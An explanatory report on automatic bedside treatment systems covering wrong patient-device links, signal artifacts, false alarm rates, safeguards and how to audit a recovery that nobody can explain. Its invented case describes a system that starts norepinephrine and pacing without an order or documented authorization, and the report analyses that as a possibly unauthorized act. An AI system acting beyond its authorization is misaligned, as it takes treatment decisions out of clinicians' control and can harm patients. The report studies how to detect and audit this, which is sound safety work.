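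That check detects when two patients are assigned to the same monitor, but not when two patients' monitors are swapped. If Ann has Ben's monitor and Ben has Ann's, each patient still has one monitor and shares it with no one, so the check finds no conflict.

A correct scan can still create a wrong link. In Northern Light's hospitals, the code on each monitor belongs to the adapter cable attached to it. Northern Light Health's *EP2DA Flash Flyer* warns that if someone moves a cable from room 8 to room 6, scanning the code in room 6 links the patient to a different monitor. Scanning can also make people less careful. When HSIB's investigators watched staff use barcodes, they saw no other identity checks.

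Radio tags can follow devices and patients without anyone scanning them. An industry demonstration, HIMSS's *Patient Device Association* (2022), showed tags and scans linking a patient to new equipment after a rapid transfer. Tags would help most when staff forget to unlink a device from a patient, because the software could detect that the patient had left the room. In a shared room, tags would need to distinguish beds a couple of meters apart. Even then, they would show only that a pump is near a patient, not that its tube runs into that patient's arm.

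#### A test pulse or a test dose

A more direct check is to send a signal into the body through the treatment device and see whether the sensor detects it. Pacing suits this well because a pulse through the chest pads produces a large spike on any heart monitor attached to the same chest, even if the pulse is too weak to trigger a beat. The system could send three weak pulses at irregular intervals and look for the same pattern in the monitor's raw signal. If the pads are on Ann and the electrodes are on Ben, the pattern won't appear. The test would take a few seconds, and a chance match would be very unlikely.

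A test dose of norepinephrine is a much weaker check. The system would have to wait for the blood pressure to respond, which can take minutes with an arm cuff. The pressure may also rise by itself, as it does after a faint. If the link is wrong, the system can detect the error only after giving the drug to the wrong person.

Neither test identifies the patient. A successful test pulse shows that the pads and electrodes are on the same person, which is enough to prevent the swap between Ann and Ben, but it can't show whether that person refused resuscitation.

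#### Biometric matching

A fingerprint, face or pattern of veins could link the body to the record without a wristband. IHE counts biometrics as strong evidence too. In an emergency, an oxygen mask may cover the face and cold hands may give a poor reading, so the match should be made when the patient is first connected. Later, software might help by comparing the shape of new heartbeats with stored ones after every disconnection and alerting a nurse if they differ. Moving the electrodes also changes the shape, so this method would raise some false alarms, and during a collapse the beats may change too much for it to work.

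#### Two people at separate places

After the reported deaths, ECRI recommended that two staff members match each patient to the monitor, one at the bedside and one at the telemetry receiver, according to Cardiovascular Business' *ECRI alert focuses on monitoring cardiac patients*. Separating them makes it harder for one to agree with the other without checking. This needs no new technology, but it takes staff time at every shift or transfer, so a hospital might reserve it for patients whose monitors can trigger treatment.

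#### Devices that sense and treat through the same connection

An implanted defibrillator (ICD) largely avoids shocking one patient based on another's heart rhythm, because the wire that senses the rhythm also delivers the shock. It doesn't look up patient data during the emergency, since a clinician has already programmed its settings. An AED's pads both sense the rhythm and deliver the shock, so they offer the same protection as long as they stay on the same person.

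Implanting an ICD largely, but not completely, ensures that it treats the right patient. A clinician could program it using another patient's results, or a clinic could file its recordings under the wrong name. The patient may also have decided since the implantation that they no longer want shocks, but the device will deliver them until someone turns that function off.

A blood pressure controller could measure one patient and treat another, because the catheter that measures the pressure and the line that delivers the drug are usually separate. A manufacturer could connect both to a single unit strapped to the patient's arm. That would protect against mix-ups when monitors are swapped or pumps are borrowed, but the unit would still need to be linked to the right patient's record to check for allergies and treatment refusals.

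### What the nurses should check first

In the hypothetical case, the log contains no identity check, so the nurses can't assume that the collapse shown on the monitor was their patient's. They should check the other patients on the ward before they investigate the machine, because if the readings came from one of them, that patient may have failing circulation and be receiving no treatment.

They can then ask the conscious patient for a name and date of birth, compare the answers with the wristband, and follow each cable and tube by hand to the monitor, the pacing unit and the pump. The serial numbers on these devices should match those in the log. If the monitor stored its raw signal, spikes at the recorded pacing times would show that the pads and electrodes were on the same person.

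With better rules, the system could have made most of these checks itself. The rules could have allowed it to pace only if the pads themselves sensed the slow heartbeat, and to start norepinephrine only if a nurse had scanned the wristband, monitor and pump since the last bed move or disconnection. Without those scans, it would have sounded an alarm instead.

### Measuring how often it happens

There are no good figures on how often monitors and pumps are linked to the wrong patient, and without them it is hard to judge whether such rules are worth the delays they cause. Research on wrong-patient drug orders shows one way to get such figures. Researchers count the orders that a clinician cancels within minutes and then places for a different patient, which usually means the first order was a mistake. CRICO's *Issue 28 Patient Safety Alerts* cites rates as high as two per 1,000 orders. AHRQ's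 *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions* reports that the rates were highest in critical care and obstetrics, where clinicians look after several patients at once.

Hospitals could count wrong device links the same way, by finding every monitor or pump that someone unlinks from one patient and quickly links to another. The 2026 IHE standard would make this easier because it includes a message for marking a link as wrong. Neither count includes the errors that nobody notices, which are the ones an automatic system would act on.

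To find mismatches, auditors would need to pick monitored patients at random and trace every connection at the bedside, from the body to the record and the pump. If 3,000 independent checks found no mismatches, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. The audit should include plenty of patients who have just changed beds or wards, because HSSIB identifies handovers and transfers as times of higher risk, and patients often move because they are getting worse.

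## Whether the signal reflects the patient's condition

A monitor on the right patient can still show a blood pressure or heart rhythm that the patient doesn't have. If it shows a pressure of 40 mmHg while the patient is eating breakfast, a nurse who sees this will check the tubing first, but a pump controller that receives only the pressure reading will act on it as if it were correct.

### Artifact, drift and delay

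Felippe and colleagues sort the threats to a blood pressure signal into artifact, drift and delay. An artifact is a change in the recorded signal caused by something other than the body function the sensor measures. Drift is an error that builds up slowly. Delay is the time between a change in the patient and the system's response, including any time the system spends working from an old reading.

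A damped arterial line gives false pressure readings. The catheter in the artery connects to a pressure sensor through a fluid-filled tube, and an air bubble, kink or small clot absorbs part of each pressure wave. The peaks come out too low and the troughs too high, so a true pressure of 120/70 might appear as 95/82. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) hardly changes, so a controller that follows it would do little. A controller that follows the peak, as the phenylephrine rule for cesarean deliveries does, would calculate a pressure 21% below baseline and run the pump at its maximum in a woman whose pressure is normal. If a clot blocks the catheter completely, the measured MAP falls too, and a norepinephrine controller would also raise the dose unnecessarily.

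Blood pressure readings from a finger cuff can drift when the hand is cold. The cuff tracks pressure by squeezing the finger just hard enough to keep the artery inside at a constant size. In a cold hand the arteries narrow, the signal weakens, and the reading may fall from 75 mmHg to 60 over an hour while the true pressure stays at 75. A controller with a target of 65 would then add norepinephrine. The drug narrows the finger's arteries further, which could lower the reading again and lead the controller to raise the dose. Felippe and colleagues warn that drift can cause persistent overtreatment or undertreatment while the curve on the screen looks smooth, because the controller is keeping the incorrect reading at its target.

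A constant error can hide a patient's need for treatment. If a nurse raises the bed by 20 cm and leaves the arterial line's sensor at its old height, the sensor reads about 15 mmHg too high. A dangerous pressure of 55 mmHg then appears as 70, and the controller may reduce the drug. The waveform still looks normal, so checking its shape would not reveal the error.

Delay is most dangerous when a signal drops out and the system holds the last value. Suppose the last good reading was 52 mmHg and the patient recovers to 80 a minute later. A controller that still uses the old reading keeps raising the norepinephrine until the signal returns. If the last reading was 70 and the patient then starts to bleed, the controller gives no extra drug and sounds no alarm. Felippe and colleagues accept holding a value across a very short gap but call it hazardous across a long one. Network delays can have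 the same effect even when the data on the screen appear continuous, so each reading needs a time stamp and an expiry time.

In one of the first trials of automatic phenylephrine, monitoring failures, mostly from shivering, interrupted the system in 7 of 60 women. The trial's abstract, *Closed-loop feedback computer-controlled infusion of phenylephrine for maintaining blood pressure* (2007), describes 53 patients, the number left after subtracting those seven. It reports that 94.6% of blood pressure readings up to the cut into the womb stayed within 20% of baseline. If the investigators excluded the seven, that figure covers only the women whose monitoring worked.

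### How often heart alarms are false

Heart rhythm alarms provide the best evidence on wrong signals, because experts can check each alarm against the recording. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco over 31 days in March 2013. There were about 2.56 million alarms from 461 patients, of which about 382,000 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists reviewed all 12,671 alarms for six serious rhythm problems and judged 88.8% false. The table shows four of the six problems, each with a treatment that an automatic system might have given.

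| Alarm | Number | False | Possible automatic treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% | Shock |
| Asystole | 792 | 67% | Drugs |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% | Pacing bursts or shock |
| Slow rhythm from the ventricles | 1,260 | 97% | Pacing |

One patient produced 45% of the reviewed alarms. This patient's heartbeats made only small waves in most of the leads (the electrodes' views of the heart's electrical signal), and the monitor failed to count many of the beats. A pacing system that relied on the same count could have paced a heart that was already beating normally. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

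Most of the true alarms didn't need treatment either. One patient had 334 true episodes of ventricular tachycardia that an implanted device ended automatically. Of the other 168 true episodes, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, and guidelines advise against drug treatment for shorter ones. Excluding the 334 episodes, a machine that treated every tachycardia alarm would have acted about 300 times for each episode that lasted at least 30 seconds.

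These are old data from one hospital, and good newer figures are scarce. In 2025, *Association of ventricular tachycardia burden with 30-day in-hospital mortality* put false tachycardia alarms at 80 to 90%, but its recordings ended in 2015. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) used VTaC, a public collection of 5,037 tachycardia alarms from three US hospitals. In VTaC, 71% of the alarms are false, but researchers assembled it to test software, so that share may not match an ordinary ward's. The share of false alarms also depends on which alarms researchers count. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed only 15.3% of alarms as false.

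Newer monitors may do better. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* compared an AI-enhanced chest patch with a standard monitor. One of the patch's 365 high-priority alarms was false, compared with 8 of the standard monitor's 20. But 361 of the patch's correct alarms were for a very fast rhythm from the heart's natural pacemaker, and a few patients could have produced most of those. For ventricular tachycardia, the patch gave three correct alarms and no false ones, while the standard monitor gave three correct and six false. That is encouraging, but there were too few of these alarms to rely on the result.

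Harvey (2023) notes in *A new algorithm for an old problem* that clinicians have also misread signals, mistaking movement for ventricular tachycardia and giving patients unnecessary drugs, heart catheterizations and even implanted devices. An automatic system could match clinicians without being perfect, but its mistakes would affect the patient sooner.

### Why most detections of a rare emergency are false

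Even an accurate detector produces mostly false detections when emergencies are rare. Suppose software analyzes 10,000 short segments of monitoring, 5 of which contain a true emergency. It detects 95% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of normal segments (its specificity). On average, it detects 4.75 of the 5 emergencies but also flags about 100 of the 9,995 normal segments, so only about 5% of its detections are true.

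A second check with the same accuracy helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's, because it passes 95% of the true detections and only 1% of the false ones. The system then treats 4.5 true emergencies and 1 false one, so about 82% of its detections are true.

The two checks' errors may not be independent. If the same problem causes both checks to err on 20 of the 100 false detections, those 20 pass. The second check still removes nearly all of the other 80, but the share of true detections among those that pass both checks falls to about 18%.

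| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks, a fifth of false detections shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| True detections | 4.75 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| False detections | 100 | 1 | 21 |
| Share that are true | 5% | 82% | 18% |
| Emergencies missed | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The last row shows that requiring the two checks to agree doubles the share of missed emergencies, whether or not their errors are independent.

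One disturbance can easily corrupt several bedside signals at once. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose movement, perhaps toothbrushing, made six of the seven ECG leads look like ventricular tachycardia. The same movement corrupted the breathing signal, and the monitor displayed a rate of 162 breaths a minute. Software that treated fast breathing as a second sign of a crisis would have counted the same movement twice. The arterial line and the finger clip that measures oxygen both showed a steady, normal pulse.

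A second check should therefore use a different sensor on a different part of the body. Another approach is to measure whatever could disturb both signals, such as movement. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* reports that adding a motion sensor to a wearable heart monitor cut its false positive rate from 14% to 4.7%.

### Needless shocks and the value of waiting

Cardiologists have already had to balance treating quickly against treating only when necessary. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that cardiologists once thought ICDs had to detect dangerous rhythms quickly and at fairly low heart rates to prevent sudden death. Devices with those settings gave many inappropriate shocks.

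Noise from a damaged wire can make an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) deliver an inappropriate shock, but more often the device measures the heart rate correctly and misidentifies where the rhythm comes from. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis of MADIT II, an earlier ICD trial, in which atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms from above the ventricles caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks. These shocks were associated with a doubled risk of death. That doesn't prove the shocks caused the extra deaths, because atrial fibrillation is more common in sicker hearts.

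The randomized trial MADIT-RIT tested whether settings that trigger treatment less readily would be better. Investigators assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ways of programming the device. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before treatment began with each.

| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
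| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Both new settings reduced inappropriate treatment, which includes pacing as well as shocks. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, report that it was 79% less frequent with high-rate programming and 76% less frequent with delayed programming than with conventional settings. Patients didn't faint more often. With high-rate programming, the rate of death from any cause was also 55% lower.

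Waiting longer before treating can therefore save lives, at least when it spares patients treatment they don't need. But MADIT-RIT doesn't show exactly how much of the benefit came from the wait. De Sensi and colleagues report a drop in deaths only in the high-rate group, whose devices waited 1.5 seconds longer at the fastest rates and also did not treat heart rates below 200 beats a minute.

ADVANCE III, a trial of 1,902 patients, tested more directly how long a device should wait before treating. Half of the devices treated once 18 of the last 24 intervals between heartbeats were short, and the other half once 30 of the last 40 were. At 188 beats a minute, the difference is about four seconds. The longer wait reduced treatments by 37%, evidently because many of the fast rhythms stopped by themselves in those few seconds. It did not increase fainting, and it had no clear effect on deaths.

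About 7% of patients whose defibrillators use modern settings receive an inappropriate shock within four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. Finding these settings took large randomized trials, even though the device has only a few treatments to choose from. The lesson also does not fully apply to bleeding, because a fast rhythm often ends without help, whereas a bleeding patient usually gets worse.

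### Safeguards

#### Plausibility limits

The simplest safeguard rejects readings that a body can't produce, such as a MAP of 300 mmHg or a jump from 60 to 140 within a second. This catches the spike that appears when a nurse flushes an arterial line. It works less well for low readings, because a disconnected line and a stopped heart can both bring the pressure close to zero within seconds. Software that discards such a reading as impossible would miss a cardiac arrest, so it should instead withhold the drug and sound an alarm.

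#### Agreement between the heart's rhythm and the pulse

If the electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical signal, seems to show ventricular fibrillation while an artery shows a strong, regular pulse, the ECG is wrong. Drew and colleagues used this test to identify false alarms. A missing pulse signal is much weaker evidence, because the finger clip may have fallen off. The emergency itself can also make the two signals disagree, as in pulseless electrical activity, and a system that waited for them to agree would miss it.

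Good pulse signals are not always available either. An arterial pressure signal was present for only 28% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues reviewed, although a finger clip was present for 96%.

Software can learn to combine these signals. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026) trained a neural network on the VTaC alarms in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*. They also trained it to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure wave through a simple model of the arteries, which made it less likely to rely on electrical noise that has no effect on blood flow. Using only the ten seconds of data before each alarm, the network recognized 95.8% of the true alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it classified as true were true.

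That would not be accurate enough to trigger a shock. The result also depends on the share of true alarms in VTaC, which is 29%. In the San Francisco study, 13% of the tachycardia alarms were true. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about half of the accepted alarms would be true.

#### Signal-quality gating

A quality gate scores the signal and blocks automatic treatment when the score is too low. When Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues removed the blood pressure signal and told their network it was missing, the network's score fell by 1.3 points out of 100. When they replaced the signal with random noise and labeled it as present, the network's score fell by 5.0 points. This was a single run, but it supports using a gate because it suggests that a system copes better with a missing signal than with a false one.

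Syed and Yasaei designed software that keeps an alarm, silences it or defers it to a person. They chose its settings so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of the silenced alarms would be real. This guarantee assumes that the alarms are independent, but many came from the same recordings. On the test set, the software silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the real ones.

They then added a learned score for how reliable the signals were, and let the software silence an alarm only when the score was high enough. The software now silenced 70.4% of the false alarms and still silenced 1.5% of the real ones. Part of the loss was statistical, because the extra score meant testing 885 possible settings instead of 59, and the guarantee becomes stricter with each one. But the reliability score didn't improve the results on deliberately degraded signals either.

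A gate that blocks treatment when the signal is poor may also withhold it from the patients who need it most, because shivering, cold hands and chest compressions all spoil signals and are common in a collapse. The gate therefore has to call a nurse whenever it blocks treatment.

An attacker could also feed a system forged readings, and checks designed to detect accidental noise may miss forged readings that look clean and consistent.

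#### An alarm that the patient can answer

A wearable defibrillator is a vest with electrodes for patients who need protection for a few weeks or months. Before it gives a shock, it vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders aloud. A patient who is awake can press a button to stop the shock. The button is an unusually independent check on the electrode signal, because pressing it shows that blood is reaching the patient's brain.

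Dang, Lacour and colleagues (2024), in *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, studied 134 patients in Berlin who wore the vest for an average of 72 days. In most cases it gave patients 25 seconds to respond to apparent fibrillation and 60 seconds for tachycardia. It gave 3,019 false alarms, nearly all from artifacts, and 78 patients had at least one. Patients stopped 61% of these alarms with the button, the rest ended by themselves, and nobody received an inappropriate shock.

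The button can also stop treatment for a rhythm that the device has detected correctly. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry in which 22 patients held off 47 shocks. In 24 of those episodes, the patient had sustained ventricular tachycardia but was awake enough to press the button.

One man in the Berlin study stopped wearing the vest because of repeated artifact alarms and then had a sudden cardiac death. The button is useless for patients who are sedated, confused or on a ventilator. It is also a poor test of whether a patient needs a vasopressor, since someone with dangerously low blood pressure can still be awake.

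#### Dose limits and fallback modes

Dose limits reduce the harm a false detection can do, though they don't make one less likely. A small first dose of norepinephrine gives a nurse time to find a blocked catheter. Felippe and colleagues also recommend cautious dose steps between cuff readings and smaller responses when confidence in the signal is low. Shocks have no equivalent safeguard, because a weaker shock may fail to end fibrillation and could still harm a patient who didn't need it.

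When the signal fails completely, the device needs a safe fallback. If it stops the norepinephrine, the blood pressure of a patient who depends on the drug could collapse within minutes. It is usually safer to keep giving the last dose based on good readings, sound an alarm and start taking readings with an arm cuff. For systems that use a cuff from the start, Felippe and colleagues want staff notified after two missed readings in a row.

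A badly chosen fallback mode can remove the patient's protection without anyone noticing. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) reviewed 35 deaths in Pennsylvania related to monitor alarms. In one case, the manufacturer had set its portable heart monitors to switch off after ten minutes without a usable signal, to save the battery. Staff had to remove and reinsert the battery to restart monitoring.

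### The signals in the invented case

In the invented case, the patient's heart rate and MAP fell together, but these may not be two independent signs of collapse. A monitor can calculate the heart rate from the pulses in an arterial line instead of from the ECG. If this one did, both numbers came from the same catheter, and a kink in it could have lowered them both.

Suppose the patient was asleep with a bent wrist, which kinked the catheter, and the system started norepinephrine and pacing. The pain of pacing through the chest woke the patient, who moved the arm and reopened the catheter. Both readings then recovered. On the monitor, the treatment would have appeared to work, although the patient's circulation had been normal all along.

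The stored signals could rule this out. If the ECG from the pacing pads shows regular beats at a normal rate just before pacing began, the slow heart rate reading was false. A pressure wave that flattened gradually before the pressure fell would suggest a blocked line. A pressure well above the patient's usual level after the recovery would suggest that the patient hadn't needed the norepinephrine.

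A safer system would have called the nurses at the first low reading and paced only if the pads' own ECG showed the slow heartbeat and a finger clip showed an equally slow pulse. It could also have asked the patient aloud to press a button. Before giving norepinephrine, it could have waited for a reading from an arm cuff, which takes less than a minute.

### How long a machine should wait

In the Amsterdam registry, the chance of survival fell by roughly 6%, in relative terms, for each minute of delay before a shock. At that rate, waiting ten seconds reduces the patient's remaining chance by about 1%, so a 50% chance of survival becomes 49.5%. In the worked example, a single check produced about 20 false detections for every true one. If ten more seconds removed all 20, waiting would save lives overall as long as a needless shock killed more than 1 patient in 4,000. If they removed only two,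 waiting would save lives only if a needless shock killed more than 1 in 400. The registry measured delays in minutes outside hospital, so its figures only approximate the effect of waiting seconds on a ward.

Nobody has good values for the other numbers. Researchers could replay continuous recordings from whole wards through the software with different waiting times to measure how quickly false detections disappear. Collections such as VTaC aren't enough because they contain only events that set off an alarm, so they omit emergencies that the monitor missed. Alarm durations suggest that even a short wait would remove many false detections. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less, although some of these may have been real.

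The waiting time should also depend on how soon a person can look at the patient. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds. Confirming an alarm isn't the same as examining the patient, but with staff that close, a 20-second wait might let someone notice a loose electrode. On a night ward where the nearest nurse is two minutes away, the same wait would help only if the false signal went away by itself.

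Recordings can't show how much harm a false treatment or a delay does. Measuring that would take a trial like MADIT-RIT that randomly assigns patients to different waiting times and counts deaths in every group. Vasopressors would need a separate trial, because a false or delayed dose does different harm than a false or delayed shock.

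## How to audit a recovery that nobody can explain

In the invented case, the patient was conscious when the nurses arrived, so few people on the ward will ask whether the system should have acted. If the patient had died with an infusion running that nobody had ordered, the hospital would probably have opened an inquiry by morning. The system's decision would have been the same in both cases, because it acted before anyone knew the outcome.

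### Why good outcomes escape review

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician operated on a man with chest pain, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew the odds both times. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, even among participants who said outcomes shouldn't count.

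Doctors also judge each other's care partly by how the patient fared. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, differing only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions out of 10, with 5 or less meaning insufficient performance. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

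The outcome also affects how much people want an investigation. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people the same three hospital incidents with different endings. Participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.73 out of 5 after a death and 4.09 after little or no harm. Both scores are high, but each story described a recognizable incident, such as a fall or a wrong dose. The invented patient got better, so the staff may not see an incident to investigate. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reports a similar error among pilots, who judged close calls much like safe flights even though a close call may depend far more on luck.

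Hospital reporting systems are also a poor way to find unexplained recoveries, because they were built to record harm and miss much of it. The inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals had recorded known cases of harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that they had missed half and investigated few of the rest. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Reporting may have improved since these patients left hospital in 2018, but a rescue is even less likely than a mild injury to count as harm.

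A hospital could avoid this problem by requiring a report whenever the machine starts a treatment without a matching order or a limit approved in advance. Software could file the report automatically, whatever happened to the patient. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* similarly recommends that surgeons review good results too and ask, "Did we get this right for the right reasons?"

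A single recovery is still some evidence that the system is useful, but not much. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can count when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, and the ward staff are in that position. Suppose the staff think the system is equally likely to be useful, in which case 50% of treated patients recover, or useless, in which case 30% recover, as they would have anyway. After one recovery, the chance that it is useful rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%.

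### Four questions to keep apart

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What the recovery adds |
|---|---|---|
| Was the act authorized? | Written permission and the history of the software's settings | Nothing |
| Was it reasonable on the information then available? | The readings and records at that moment | Very little |
| Did it cause the recovery? | Stored signals, and trials on similar patients | It is the event to explain |
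| Would the same rule be safe next time? | The system's behavior on many other patients | One case |

The answers can differ. A system might have permission to pace the heart, respond sensibly to an incorrect heart rate reading, and make no difference to a patient who had only fainted.

The auditor doesn't need medical evidence to check whether the treatment was authorized. Someone should be able to produce the document that allowed the software to start norepinephrine and pacing, showing its limits, its date and who approved it. The settings history should show who connected the pump and when. If nobody can find either record, the auditor should classify the act as unauthorized, because otherwise a system with no records would be judged less harshly than one that broke a clear prohibition.

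To judge whether the act was reasonable, reviewers should see only the information the system had when it acted or could have obtained in time, such as a reading from an arm cuff. They should not learn how the patient did, and the auditor should mix the case with others so that its oddity doesn't reveal the outcome. Expert reviewers need these precautions too. In the survey by Lea and colleagues, which included only 41 safety experts, 15% of them chose a punitive recommendation after little or no harm and 24% after a death.

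### Whether the treatment caused the recovery

Whether a treatment caused a recovery depends on what would have happened to the same patient without it, which nobody can observe. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) distinguishes whether aspirin will cure Ann's headache from whether the aspirin she took made it go away. A trial can answer the first question by comparing groups, but it usually gives only a range of probabilities for the second.

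Suppose a large randomized trial found that 50% of patients with this kind of collapse recover with automatic treatment and 30% without it. No such trial exists, so these numbers are only illustrative. The table shows three ways 100 patients could produce that result.

| Type of patient | Treatment never prevents a recovery | Identical patients, chance decides | Treatment prevents as many recoveries as possible |
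|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Doesn't recover either way | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Share of treated recoveries due to treatment | 40% | 70% | 100% |

In every column, 50 patients recover if everyone gets the treatment and 30 recover if nobody does. Researchers can't use the trial to tell the columns apart, because they never observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

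Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the figure in the last row the probability of necessity. It is the probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the treatment. When nothing confounds the comparison, the figure is at least

1 − (recovery rate without treatment ÷ recovery rate with treatment) = 1 − 30/50 = 40%

The figure is exactly 40% only if the treatment never prevents a recovery, an assumption called monotonicity. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation* that data can sometimes disprove this assumption but never confirm it. The assumption is doubtful here because a badly timed pacing pulse can set off fibrillation, and norepinephrine makes a weak heart work harder.

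The middle column assumes that the patients have no hidden differences and that chance decides who recovers. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that the probability of necessity is then the share who don't recover without treatment, which is 70%. They also prove that allowing for pure chance does not change the general limits, so without a further assumption the probability stays between 40% and 100%.

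The machine deserves the most credit for each recovery in the last column, but it is also most dangerous there. It rescues 50 patients and prevents 30 others from recovering, while in the first column it rescues 20 and harms nobody. The net gain is 20 patients in both cases. Even strong evidence that the machine saved one patient is therefore not evidence that it is safe for the next.

#### What the calculation takes for granted

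The range applies only if this patient resembles those in the trial. A trial assigns treatment by chance, but on the ward the system picks whom to treat, and its choice may be related to who would have recovered anyway. Tian and Pearl show how records of ordinary use can help account for this selection.

Suppose the system treats 60 of 100 such patients on wards and 35 of them recover, while 25 of the 40 it leaves untreated also recover. If the trial's estimate is right and 30 of the 100 would recover without treatment, only 5 of those 30 can be in the treated group, because the other 25 are in the untreated group. The treatment then caused at least 30 of the 35 recoveries in the treated group, or 86%.

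The auditor also has to specify the alternative to the treatment. Dawid and colleagues note that if Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. On a staffed ward, the realistic alternative to automatic treatment is an alarm that brings a nurse. If 45% of patients would recover with the alarm, the lower limit drops from 40% to 10%.

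#### Narrowing the range

Facts about the patient can narrow the range a great deal. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which a treatment doubles recovery from 18% to 36%, so it causes at least half of the recoveries among treated patients. In one half of the patients, it raises recovery from 12% to 60%, and this minimum rises to 80%. In the other half, it reduces recovery from 24% to 12%, and the minimum falls to zero. In the invented case, the cause of the collapse could make that kind of difference. Pacing helps when the heart's own signal is blocked, but a faint passes without pacing. The ECG from just before pacing began might show which of these happened.

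Data on how the treatment works can lower the upper limit. In the aspirin example, 30% recover with the drug and 12% without, which gives a range of 60–100%. If the drug's whole effect passes through one intermediate step, and researchers have measured how the drug affects that step and how the step affects recovery, the range can shrink to 60–76%. For pacing, the obvious step to check is whether each pulse triggered a heartbeat.

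An auditor may be able to check directly whether pacing drove this patient's heart. If the artery shows a pulse wave after every pacing spike, the pacing was driving the heart. If the spikes and the pulse waves have no fixed relation, the pacing probably did nothing. The ECG alone can mislead, because the muscle twitches that pacing causes can look like heartbeats.

Timing can rule out norepinephrine as the cause. Suppose the catheter held 0.5 mL of salt solution between the drug and the vein, and the pump ran at 6 mL an hour. The drug would have taken five minutes to reach the patient, so it can't explain a recovery two minutes after the pump started. Blood pressure also takes time to respond once the drug arrives. Felippe and colleagues give a delay of 3 to 5 minutes for a change in the norepinephrine rate, but the delay depends on the equipment, so the auditor should measure it on the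 actual pump and tubing.

### The record an auditor needs

Software stores only the data its developers chose to keep. Devices already in use record some of what an audit needs. The table shows what they typically store, though this varies by device model.

| | ICD | AED | Drug pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | The heart's signal around a treated episode | The signal from the pads | None |
| Clock | Its own | Its own | Its own or the hospital network's |
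| Patient | Entered by the clinic | None | Only if staff linked the pump |
| Decision | Intervals, rhythm type and settings | Shock or no shock | None, since it follows the rate it receives |
| Treatment | Pacing and shocks delivered | Shocks delivered | Rates, calculated volume and alarms |
| People's actions | Changes to the settings | Use of the shock button on some models | Key presses |

An ICD comes closest to keeping a complete record, largely because one device does the sensing, deciding and treating. The invented system splits these tasks among a monitor, a pump, a pacing unit and a server, so no single device records everything.

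The auditor needs the raw waveforms from before, during and after the event. A patient's chart often keeps only a number every few minutes, which can't reveal a kinked catheter. Monitors may overwrite the full waveform within days, so someone has to copy it quickly.

The devices' clocks also have to agree. Suppose the drug pump recorded its start at 3:12:00 and the monitor recorded the rise in blood pressure at 3:12:40. The drug seems to have worked within 40 seconds. But if the monitor's clock is a minute fast, the pressure really rose at 3:11:40, before the pump started.

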